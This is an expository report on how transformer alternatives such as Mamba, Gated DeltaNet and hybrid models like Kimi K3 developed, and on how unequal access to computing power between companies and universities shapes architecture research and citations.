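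$$h_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

Recurrence returned only after researchers had changed it to suit GPUs. In the changed version, a GPU can merge many pairs of steps at once, then merge the results, and so on, getting through 1,024 steps in about ten rounds.

Gu and Dao worked at universities, and their largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, took about six times the compute of an academic-scale run. It matched transformers twice its size on the benchmarks they used. But models with a fixed-size memory are bad at exact retrieval, and companies that built larger versions usually kept some attention layers. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, which has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer.

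Alibaba's Qwen team chose Gated DeltaNet instead. When the team introduced its three-to-one layout in September 2025, it said that Gated DeltaNet learned better than Mamba2 from examples in the input, and that the mixture was more efficient to run and performed better than either kind of layer alone. Qwen3.5 keeps this layout.

The Chinese company MiniMax went in the opposite direction. Its main models in the first half of 2025 had seven linear layers for each full-attention layer, but M2, released that October, uses full attention throughout. MiniMax explained that its hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale they were weak at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. It also said that standard tools for running models efficiently did not yet work well with linear layers, so much of the theoretical saving disappeared in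 practice.

In the same week, the Chinese company Moonshot published *Kimi Linear*, its report on a hybrid of linear and full attention that beat full attention alone. Zhang and colleagues tested the hybrid on short inputs, long inputs and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. They tried several ratios of linear to full-attention layers, and three to one worked best.

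The two companies did not necessarily contradict each other. MiniMax's linear layers let old content fade at fixed rates and could not overwrite a particular entry, while Moonshot's layers could overwrite one. Moonshot also kept more full attention. MiniMax had good reasons to give up on its own hybrid, but those reasons applied less strongly to hybrids in general. If other companies had copied its decision, they would have missed a design that worked.

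### What the leading open-weight models use

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can also inspect its architecture. Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared these models with proprietary ones on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, at 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

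Kimi K3.1 Pro is a hybrid. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a refined form of Gated DeltaNet that its developer introduced in *Kimi Linear*. Several other developers have chosen similar layouts.

| Model | Cheaper layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers | 24 layers that attend to the whole input |
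| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers | 24 layers that attend to at most 2,048 selected tokens |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5 | Three Gated DeltaNet layers out of every four | Full attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi Delta Attention | Sparse attention |
| OLMo3 | Three out of every four layers attend only to nearby tokens | Full attention |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | Attention to nearby tokens | Attention to the whole input |

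All six keep some form of attention, and four combine it with recurrence. Wang and colleagues call hybrids a mainstream choice and use both Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 as baselines, although only Qwen3.5 has recurrent layers.

Developers moved to these layouts mainly to save money on long inputs. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that each head in a Kimi Delta Attention layer, one of the units that run side by side within it, stores a 128-by-128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, however long the input. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of length 128 stores 256 numbers per token, so beyond 64 tokens it stores more than the matrix does. At a million tokens, the longest input K3 accepts, it would store over 15,000 times as much. K3's own attention layers compress their keys and values, so the real difference is smaller.

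Raschka describes most of K3's new components as more efficient versions of existing ones. One exception is a mechanism that lets a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, which adds about 4% to the cost of training and brings a small but consistent gain in quality. Kimi says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor, and credits the new architecture along with better data and training methods. Because the company changed all of these together, the recurrent layers' contribution can't be determined from that figure.

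For K3, Moonshot also had to solve one of the software problems that MiniMax had complained about. Companies that serve models save money with prefix caching, which stores the work already done on a piece of text and reuses it when the same text comes up again. The usual method does not suit Kimi Delta Attention, so Moonshot wrote its own and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Moonshot charges $3.00 per million tokens of new input but $0.30 for cached input, and more than 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache. At exactly 90%, the average price is $0.57, about a fifth of what customers would pay without caching.

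AI may be reducing these obstacles. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising GPU code. If models can write fast code for unusual operations, researchers working on capsule networks or other neglected designs no longer have to wait for a willing specialist. Developers with the best models and the most GPUs would still benefit first.

University researchers contributed much of the theory behind hybrids, but companies decided which versions became widely known. Hybrids would probably have spread without Moonshot and Alibaba, since NVIDIA was building its own with Mamba2 layers. The delta rule, which lets a model overwrite a specific memory, might have remained little used without those two companies.

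### Jones's complaint and Kaiser's reply

Jones sees these changes as variations on one architecture. In his October 2025 talk, he said that record amounts of money and talent had narrowed research. Investors want returns, and researchers who assume that three or four other groups are working on the same idea rush out safe papers to publish first. He suggested that even people on million-dollar salaries may feel they have to prove their worth with easy results. He said he was drastically reducing his own work on transformers.

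He compared the situation with the years before 2017, when researchers spent their time on small improvements to recurrent networks that the transformer soon made irrelevant. But some of that work turned out to be useful later, since Gated DeltaNet's fading factor does much the same job as an LSTM's forget gate.

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that Jones co-founded, tries to work differently. An employee proposed a network whose units synchronise somewhat as brain cells do, and Jones gave him a week to explore it. The result, the Continuous Thought Machine, earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026) reports Jones's claim that the network's confidence closely matches its accuracy, so that when it is 80% confident that a picture shows a cat, it is right 80% of the time. This is useful, but it does not show that the design could compete with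 transformers at language.

Jones's testimony is good evidence of how the pressure feels to a prominent researcher. It is weaker evidence that money narrowed the field, because he also says people have stopped looking for something better because transformers work so well. Researchers might stop looking even with patient investors and no competitors, and they might be right to. Jones does not want the field to abandon transformers. At the MUIP event in March 2026 he said they still had enormous value to offer, and recommended that companies give a few teams 5–10% of their time for research without pressure.

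Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's authors, argued the other side against Jones, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI at an event in San Francisco on 5 May 2026. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) billed it as a boxing match of ideas, with the volume of applause deciding the winner. Kaiser's three opponents work for companies that develop alternatives to the transformer, so they have an interest in the outcome. These companies also show that some investors do pay for exploration.

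Kaiser defends transformers largely by pointing to what they already do. In an interview for Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, he said that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had increased his own research productivity tenfold. Yet he was unsure whether transformers could ever generalise as people do. He and Jones agree that transformers are very useful and may have limits, but in practice they disagree about how much to spend on looking for alternatives now. Kaiser's productivity gains are a good reason to keep using transformers, but they cannot show what another design would have achieved with the same investment.

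### The Frankle–Rush wager

In a similar disagreement, Jonathan Frankle bet fellow researcher Sasha Rush that transformers would still be ahead on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the same question, quotes the proposition they bet on. Every part of it except the date is hard to apply.

| Wording | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| "a Transformer-like model" | Nearly three-quarters of Kimi K3's layers are recurrent, but it has attention layers too, and its overall layout comes from the transformer. |
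| "will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" | The best models are proprietary, and their developers keep most details of the architecture secret. |
| "in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" | The proposition does not list the tasks, and developers now compete largely on coding and long office assignments. |

Hybrids are hard to classify partly because attention and linear memory are mathematically so close. If an attention layer used the plain match $q_t \cdot k_i$ as its weight, without the exponential and without making the weights sum to one, its output could be rearranged:

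$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big) q_t = S_t q_t$$

This is the simplest linear model. If it counts as a kind of attention, every model in the table of open-weight designs could be called a transformer. But only a quarter of K3's layers would qualify under a definition that requires a transformer to be able to look back at each earlier token separately.

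The bettors have settled at least one borderline case, mixture-of-experts models, which split some layers into many parts and use only a few for each token. Rush told a trader on Manifold that such a model counts as a transformer if its experts are transformers. That answer does not cover models in which recurrent layers replace most of the attention.

Forecasters have favoured Frankle. Manifold's traders at one point gave the proposition a 64% chance, while 19 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus (2024) put the chance at 98% on a nearly identical question. Some of the gap may come from different dates or different readings of "transformer". One Manifold trader who had bet against transformers sold his position because he expected researchers to turn from architecture to better reinforcement learning. If he is right, transformers could keep their lead because fewer people would be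 trying to replace them.

Frankle has the better case on a loose reading, since every leading open-weight model whose design is described above still uses attention. But his victory would be poor evidence that the transformer led on merit, because he would also win if nobody had paid for a serious test of its rivals.

### What case histories can establish

The cases show path dependence, meaning that a design's success can depend on the order of events as well as on its quality. Convolutional networks changed much less between 1989 and 2012 than the chips and data available to train them. A new training algorithm made DeltaNet practical without changing its memory rule. In both cases, researchers had neglected a good idea for reasons other than how it performed in a fair test.

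These cases cannot establish how often luck decides whether an architecture succeeds. Historians of technology can recognise a neglected idea most easily when it later succeeds. A good design that was never properly tested looks much like a bad one, and capsule networks could be either. People also rarely discuss designs that suited GPUs, were properly tested and failed, so a collection of famous cases probably exaggerates the role of luck.

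The historical record also can't show what an abandoned design would have achieved. Recurrence is the closest example of such a design being tried again, but the newer recurrent models Mamba and Gated DeltaNet differ from the LSTMs that lost to the transformer, and they benefited from years of work on data and training methods. Finding out how good LSTMs could have been would require training them today at the same scale and with the same care as a transformer.

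## How unequally computing power is shared

Hardly anyone could retrain an LSTM at the scale of a current transformer, because a few companies control most of the necessary chips. This inequality is the best-documented part of the argument about money and architecture, but its causes and its effects on research are much less clear.

### Who has the chips

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 17.1 million H100s, the NVIDIA GPU that researchers use as a common unit, according to an estimate in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of this computing power, up from 63% in early 2024.

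Chip ownership is a rough guide to who does research, because cloud companies rent out many of their chips, and Google and Meta use some of theirs to choose adverts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what five leading developers actually used.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
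| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together these five used about 6.1 million, more than a third of the world's total. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its share for research and training and the rest to serve customers. At the end of the year, the half for research and training came to about 870,000 H100s. Split equally among 5,000 people, that would be about 170 each.

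Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities shrank. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold. Over six years, those rates amount to a 34-fold increase for the public sector and nearly 390-fold for companies. Public researchers can therefore run tests that were beyond them in 2019, but they have fallen behind companies. This gap matters most for testing whether a design still works at the largest sizes.

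The gap is even wider in finished models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies produced 87, universities one, companies and universities together five, and other organisations two. A model is notable if it advances the state of the art, has historical significance or attracts many citations, and these criteria favour large models. They also leave out much architecture research. A university group can invent a layer used in a famous model and not appear in the count, because the model is credited to the company that trained it. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, which limits what outsiders can learn from them.

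### What individual researchers can use

National totals of computing power are a poor guide to what a doctoral student can run. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, surveyed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing. The survey ran for 17 days in July 2021 and drew 312 responses, of which 229 gave a number of GPUs.

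About 62% of those 229 had fewer than eight GPUs. The 15 best-equipped people had more than 100 each and together held 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey, an average of about 640 each. The 87.8% of respondents with the fewest GPUs held 9.7% of the total, an average of about five each. More than half of all participants said that in the past year they had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects.

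These figures may overstate the inequality, since a respondent who shares a cluster of 3,000 GPUs with hundreds of others might report all 3,000. But the survey also counted an old gaming card and a new data-centre chip as one GPU each, which hides some of the inequality.

Lee and colleagues found no significant gap in computing power between industry and academia. They attributed most of the difference to a few extreme cases, which were most common in large companies. But a survey of this size could easily miss a real gap. The number of GPUs differed significantly among the five job groups overall, though not between any two individual groups. Researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, so how much compute people need depends heavily on what they are trying to find out.

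*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports how 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries answered similar questions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped could keep four for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest kind of GPU. Few could rent more, because 85% had no budget for cloud computing. One respondent, at an American liberal arts college, had four gaming cards in a desktop computer. The team recruited this small sample through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the results are more useful as examples of academic conditions than as estimates of how common those conditions are.

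The team also estimated how long such equipment would take to train particular models. Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. With the best combination of efficiency methods, four A100s, the generation before the H100, could train it in 18 days. The largest Mamba model would take the same four GPUs 133 days. These times are optimistic because the team extrapolated from a few training steps, and a real run also has crashes and queues.

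An academic-scale run needs a little under half as much compute as Pythia-1B. At the speeds that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, it would take four A100s about eight days. If the GPUs reached only a quarter of their peak speed, which is more typical, it would take four weeks. Comparing two designs with three random seeds each would occupy the machine for between seven weeks and six months, not counting tuning. A university group can therefore do a careful architecture test at this size, but it may have to give up nearly everything else.

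Between 70% and 80% of the respondents used their GPUs for less demanding tasks, such as adapting existing models, running them, or training small ones, while 17% trained language models or similar systems from scratch, all with fewer than a billion parameters. This puts new architectures at a particular disadvantage, because anyone can download a trained transformer and adapt it in an afternoon, but no such model exists for a design that nobody has trained at scale.

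A more recent survey, by the consultancy Technopolis, covers users of computing facilities in Britain. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that almost half of respondents worked on local or private clusters. National facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. The way Technopolis invited responses probably overrepresented people who already use those facilities, and it may have missed researchers with no access to any large machine.

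### Who gained and who lost after 2012

Surveys describe a gap at one moment, but Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to find out whether deep learning had caused one. They gathered 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering. They treated AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a shock, a largely unexpected event that suddenly made GPUs valuable for AI research but not for most other computer science.

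The difficulty is to know what would have happened without the shock. Companies might have published more at every kind of conference after 2012 anyway. Ahmed and Wahed used a method called generalised synthetic control, which builds an imaginary version of each AI conference from the history of the others. In its simplest form, the estimated effect on conference *i* in year *t* is

$$\hat\delta_{it} = Y_{it} - \hat\lambda_i^{\top}\hat f_t$$

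Here *Y* is the number of papers that a group, such as large technology companies, actually published there. The method extracts the trends *f* from conferences outside AI, then uses data from before 2012 to estimate λ, which measures how closely each AI conference followed those trends.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
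| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The gain for companies was large compared with their average of only 23 papers a year at each computer science conference. Companies also tended to partner with elite universities. The division was therefore partly between rich and poor universities, which a comparison of industry with academia would not show.

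These results are good evidence that the rise of deep learning caused a change in who published at AI conferences, because its timing was hard to predict and the comparison removes trends that affected all of computer science. One weakness is that researchers can move between fields. If a strong university's software engineering researchers switched to AI, the AI conferences would gain papers and the comparison conferences would lose them, so the method would count the same move twice.

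The case that computing power was the reason is much weaker, because 2012 changed other things too. Deep learning suddenly had commercial value, so companies had more reason to do research and hire researchers. Ahmed and Wahed themselves cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large companies between 2004 and 2018. A university that lost its best deep learning researchers would have published less even if it had plenty of GPUs.

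AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards, which even a modest university department could have afforded. If computing power caused the gap between companies and universities, the gap should have stayed small at first and widened as leading models outgrew such equipment, rather than opening as soon as companies began hiring researchers, as it should have if hiring was the cause.

As evidence for the role of compute, Ahmed and Wahed analysed the text of the papers and found that large technology companies wrote more about deep learning than universities did. This fits their explanation, but companies would also have written more about deep learning if they had hired the specialists in it. Deep learning probably caused the divergence that Ahmed and Wahed established between companies and universities, and compute is one of several plausible reasons.

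### The retreat from expensive topics

Ahmed and Wahed, with Neil Thompson of MIT, reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies acquired computing power and researchers over the same period, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among models in the top quarter for compute in their period, the share made by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

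The team then examined some 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, counting terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in each subfield's abstracts from 2012 to 2021. A 10% rise in these terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

The falling academic share of papers on subjects that need a lot of computing power could have causes other than universities being forced out. Academics may publish as many papers as before while companies publish more. A paper that a professor writes with a Google researcher also drops out of the academic-only count, although the collaboration may have given her access to more GPUs. Such collaborations are common enough to matter, since they produced about a fifth of the large models after 2012. The evidence on models is stronger than the evidence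 on topics, because universities clearly stopped making most of the large models.

Perhaps the most important change for architecture research is that academics came to rely on models made by companies. Google released BERT, a transformer for analysing text, in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying or using BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Using company models is a sensible way to work with few GPUs, but it also means that researchers start from an architecture a company chose, whether or not they think it is the best.

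### Public computing programmes

The obvious remedy is for governments to buy computers and let researchers use them. The United States launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It pools computers and other resources from public agencies and companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent programme with its own operations centre. The National Science Foundation, which runs NAIRR, says the pilot has supported more than 800 projects. In August 2026 the foundation also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs.

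Britain spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource, which consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In Switzerland, Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed a plan to give universities access to 10,000 H100s. In September 2025, Germany opened JUPITER, a European supercomputer with about 24,000 GPUs of the same generation as the H100.

The size of these programmes can be compared with that of a single training run by a leading company. Stanford HAI reports that the most demanding models have drawn over 100 megawatts during training, and that leading models have trained for more than 100 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips. A run at 100 megawatts for 100 days would therefore use about 71,000 H100s for a total of some 170 million GPU-hours. This estimate is rough, but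 the differences below are too large for a modest error to matter.

| Resource | Approximate number of H100-class GPUs | Time needed for one such run | Academic-scale runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | 3,800 | 5 years | 100 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 3.6 years | 150 |
| Swiss universities' allocation | 10,000 | 2 years | 270 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 10 months | 650 |
| OpenAI's research half, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 8 days | 24,000 |

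Each row assumes that nobody uses the machines for anything else. The NAIRR figure is the least certain. It comes from Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, an article on a commercial grants website, which gives a total of 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and attributes that number to NSF. The conversion to H100s assumes that the total counts 16-bit operations, the kind most often used in training.

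None of these programmes could let universities compete with a leading company at training the largest models, but they look much more useful for testing architectures. The cloud company Voltage Park gave NAIRR one million H100-hours, according to NSF. A leading company's training run would use that up in 14 hours, but it would cover about 1,100 academic-scale runs, or 18 runs that each train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. How the programme divides the time matters a great deal, because an even split among 800 projects would give each one 1,250 hours, which is enough for one academic-scale run but not for a comparison of two designs.

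The most detailed evidence of what users did comes from the British programme. Salmon describes an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which found that 43 universities had run 414 projects. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths of all users, including those in companies, said access had led to innovations, new products or new services. But people who have received free computing time are likely to speak well of it, so comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed out would be a stronger test.

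Capacity was sufficient during the period that London Economics studied, but demand has since begun to strain it, partly because the government also gives computing time to start-ups. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. That is growth of about 1.8-fold a year over five years, while the world's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Britain's share of the total could therefore shrink even if the government keeps its promise.

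ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre used a large public allocation of computing power to train Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025. It has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, the larger version took about 8,000 times the compute of an academic-scale run. The team changed some components, including the function that each unit applies to its input, but kept the transformer. Lack of compute can't explain that choice. The team may have judged the transformer the best design, or it may have been unwilling to risk a large public investment on a less familiar one.

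### Why unequal access does not prove a wrong direction

Some concentration of computing power is necessary to test architectures at scale. If OpenAI had divided its 870,000 research GPUs equally among 100,000 researchers, each would have had about nine. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would then have taken a researcher more than eight months. Large tests therefore require many people to share a machine, and somebody has to decide whose idea is tested first.

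A company with that many GPUs could also explore more widely than universities can. At 24,000 academic-scale runs a day, OpenAI would have needed about three hours to do one run for each of the 2,919 architecture papers that Wang and colleagues counted, assuming the code already existed. The public does not know how many unusual designs such companies try, and cannot infer it from the distribution of chips. The companies may have tested hundreds of alternatives and found good reasons to keep the transformer, or they may have used nearly all their computing power to improve it.

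Universities also continue to contribute ideas. They produced 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' institutions Stanford HAI could identify, and more of the 100 most-cited papers than any other sector. Gu and Dao developed Mamba at universities, and companies later built larger versions. In that case, unequal access to computing power delayed the large-scale test and left it to companies, but the idea still spread.

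The inequality would do more damage if small tests were misleading. If a design's advantage at one billion parameters usually holds at a hundred billion, a group with four GPUs can find a better architecture and give companies a good reason to try it. But the group can't tell good designs from bad ones if the advantage often disappears or reverses, and the field then has to rely on the few companies that can, and on their willingness to publish failed designs.

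## Whether more compute brings more influence

A group with few GPUs can still influence the field if other researchers notice its ideas, build on them and use them in large models. Four studies offer evidence on whether groups with more resources have more of this influence. Three rely mainly on citations, which measure attention, and the fourth traces the ideas in two well-known models back to the experiments that introduced them. None of the studies assigned GPUs at random, so they can show that resources and influence are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

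### GPUs and citations in language research

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from the main tracks of three leading language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to find the GPUs that each paper mentioned, after testing it on 400 hand-labelled papers. They measured a paper's GPU capability as the number of GPUs in its largest set-up multiplied by each GPU's peak speed. Only 5,360 papers, or 38.5%, gave both the type and the number of GPUs, so the results describe only those papers.

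The citation results cover papers from 2020 to 2023, because later ones had had little time to collect citations. In each of those years, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability had 84–90% of the total capability but only 27–32% of the citations. Hardware was thus much more concentrated than citations, but this is a weak test of whether hardware helps, because more GPUs could bring more citations without bringing proportionally more. If GPUs made no difference, the top fifth would have received about 20% of the citations, and it received 1.35 to 1.6 times that.

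Papers with many GPUs also tend to differ in topic and team size. To allow for this, the team fitted a regression to 2,194 papers:

$$\text{citation percentile} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10}(\text{GPU capability}) + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

Ten times the computing capability is associated with a citation percentile 3.52 points higher (β, with a 95% interval from 1.27 to 5.77), after controlling for conference, year, topic, and the number of authors and institutions. The citation percentile is a paper's rank among papers on the same topic from the same year, so a paper in the middle scores 50. If a typical paper that used one GPU ranks at 50, a similar paper that used ten would rank at about 53 or 54.

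The other statistic, R², is the share of the variation in rank that a regression accounts for. It runs from 0, when the regression explains none of it, to 1, when the regression predicts every paper's rank exactly. Adding GPU capability raised R² by 0.0042, or less than half a percentage point. Someone who guessed which of two otherwise similar papers ranks higher by always picking the one with more GPU capability would be right about 52% of the time. This estimate comes from a rough conversion that treats rank and GPU capability as bell-shaped.

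This figure is tiny partly because citations are hard to predict. In a slightly smaller sample, conference, year, topic and team size together explained only 9% of the variation. Adding the authors' earlier citations, their experience and the visibility of their institutions raised this to 13%. GPU capability predicts a paper's rank poorly, as does almost everything else that researchers can measure in advance.

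Ranks also hide how uneven citations are, because a paper with thousands of citations ranks only slightly above one with a few hundred. When Chen and colleagues modelled the number of citations instead, ten times the GPU capability was associated with 61% more citations on average. The difference was 19% in a version that gives less weight to the most-cited papers, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from a few very highly cited papers. Papers in the top fifth for GPU capability were 1.5 times as likely as others to be among the most-cited 20%, but 2.1 times as likely to be among the most-cited 5%. Because a few papers set much of a field's direction, compute may matter more for influence than the difference of 3.52 percentile points suggests.

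The study's estimate could be too low for several reasons. It compares papers only with others on the same topic, so it misses any advantage a group gains when GPUs let it work on a more popular topic. The sample also excludes technical reports, where companies often describe their largest projects. Finally, GPU capability does not measure how long anyone used the hardware. The team checked 240 papers that named their GPUs, and only 92 gave any indication of running time or total use.

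Reputation could make the estimate too high, since well-known groups tend to have more GPUs and would attract citations anyway. Controlling for the authors' and institutions' records reduced the difference from 3.13 to 2.74 points in the smaller sample. With a ranking from the citation database OpenAlex instead, the difference was only 1.26 points and could easily have been zero. Most likely, a typical paper gains a little attention from more hardware or from something that comes with it.

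### What papers leave out about their GPUs

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. They found 5,889 such papers among the 34,828 that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. They then added 751 papers rejected by or withdrawn from the conference ICLR and removed 123 duplicates that had also gone to other conferences in the collection, which gives the total of 6,517 in their abstract.

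The share of accepted papers on foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Herding could explain this rise, but so could good judgement, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave thousands of researchers the same strong reason to change topic at once.

The typical accepted paper used four GPUs, the same number that the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use for days at a time. The average was 46 because a few projects used far more. Most published research on foundation models therefore uses hardware that a university group might have, and much of it adapts or tests models that companies have already trained.

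The paper's summary cautiously reports that computing power correlates with citations, but not strongly with whether the authors work in universities or companies. The main text is less consistent, because the discussion concludes that more GPUs do not inherently bring more impact, while the conclusion claims that access to more GPU power makes publication in a leading venue more likely.

The evidence better supports the cautious version of the claim that more compute brings more influence. ICLR was the only one of the eight conferences to publish its rejected papers, so the data can't show how GPUs affect acceptance anywhere else. Rejected ICLR papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two groups looked very similar overall. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing speed. However, institutions with very fast hardware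 also tend to have famous researchers, and these correlations don't adjust for that. Chen and colleagues, who adjusted for some of these differences, found that the number of GPUs predicted citations more consistently than how new the GPUs were.

The survey in the same study is more informative because it shows how unreliable published GPU figures are. Hao and colleagues asked 229 first authors about 312 of their papers, and they could give the number of GPUs used for 288. Two researchers who read the same papers found a number in 172, and the language model the team used on its whole collection found one in only 116. Across the full collection, the model found the number of GPUs in 16.5% of papers and the type in 24.2%.

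Even the published numbers were often wrong. In 140 cases, the team could compare a figure from the paper with the author's own answer.

| Author's answer compared with the paper | Share of the 140 papers |
|---|---|
| More GPUs than the paper stated | 46.4% |
| The same number | 38.6% |
| Fewer GPUs than the paper stated | 15.0% |

Some authors said they had left experiments out of the final paper. Others had used several set-ups and described only the main one. The survey recruited people through university mailing lists and social media and offered them gift cards. Few respondents worked in companies, so the survey provides little evidence of how much companies leave out.

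These errors matter because random mistakes in a measurement usually make its correlation with anything else look weaker. If *x* is the true GPU capability, on the logarithmic scale, and *e* is the error in the recorded value, a simple regression finds

$$\beta_{\text{observed}} = \beta_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If half of the variation in the recorded values were error, the true effect would be twice the observed one, or about seven points instead of 3.52. The real proportion is unknown. Errors that depend on who is reporting could also distort the result in either direction, for instance if companies hide their largest experiments. Chen and colleagues found that papers with company authors were about as likely as others to describe their GPUs, which is mildly reassuring, but the descriptions may not have been equally complete.

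### Who gets cited for architecture

Neither of these studies singles out architecture. Wang and colleagues did so in the survey behind their count of 2,919 papers, though they compared the authors' affiliations and not their GPUs. University and independent researchers working alone wrote about a third of the papers and received less than 10% of the citations. The gap per paper follows from those two shares:

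$$\frac{0.10 \div \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.90 \div \tfrac{2}{3}} = \frac{0.30}{1.35} = \frac{2}{9}$$

On average, papers written only by academics received at most about 22% as many citations as the other papers. The survey counted 117,629 citations to the 2,859 papers it could match to citation records, which works out to at most about 12 per academic-only paper and at least 55 per other paper.

The survey defines industry very broadly, counting a paper as involving industry if even one author worked at a company, a government body, an independent research institute or a nonprofit outside a university. This includes Gated DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang worked on as an intern at NVIDIA. The survey therefore compares papers written only by academics with all other papers, many of which also had academic authors.

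The totals also aren't adjusted for each paper's age. A paper from November 2023 had three years to collect citations before the team counted them, while one from October 2026 had at most a month. If academics wrote more of the recent papers, age would explain part of the gap. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), an earlier comparison of companies, largely avoided this problem by counting only citations from a paper's year of publication and the next three years.

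A third difficulty is that people cite papers for different reasons. A company's report on a new model counts as an architecture paper if it describes a change to the model's design and includes some experiments. Thousands of researchers may cite it because they used the model, whether or not they are interested in its architecture. A university group that publishes a new layer but no useful model gets no citations of this kind.

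Other evidence suggests that the gap is real, even if two ninths exaggerates it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined the funding of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences. Among those from 2018 to 2022, 12% of papers with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may, however, choose to fund groups that are already successful. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) accounted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige, and still found that teams made up entirely of company researchers were more likely to write highly cited papers.

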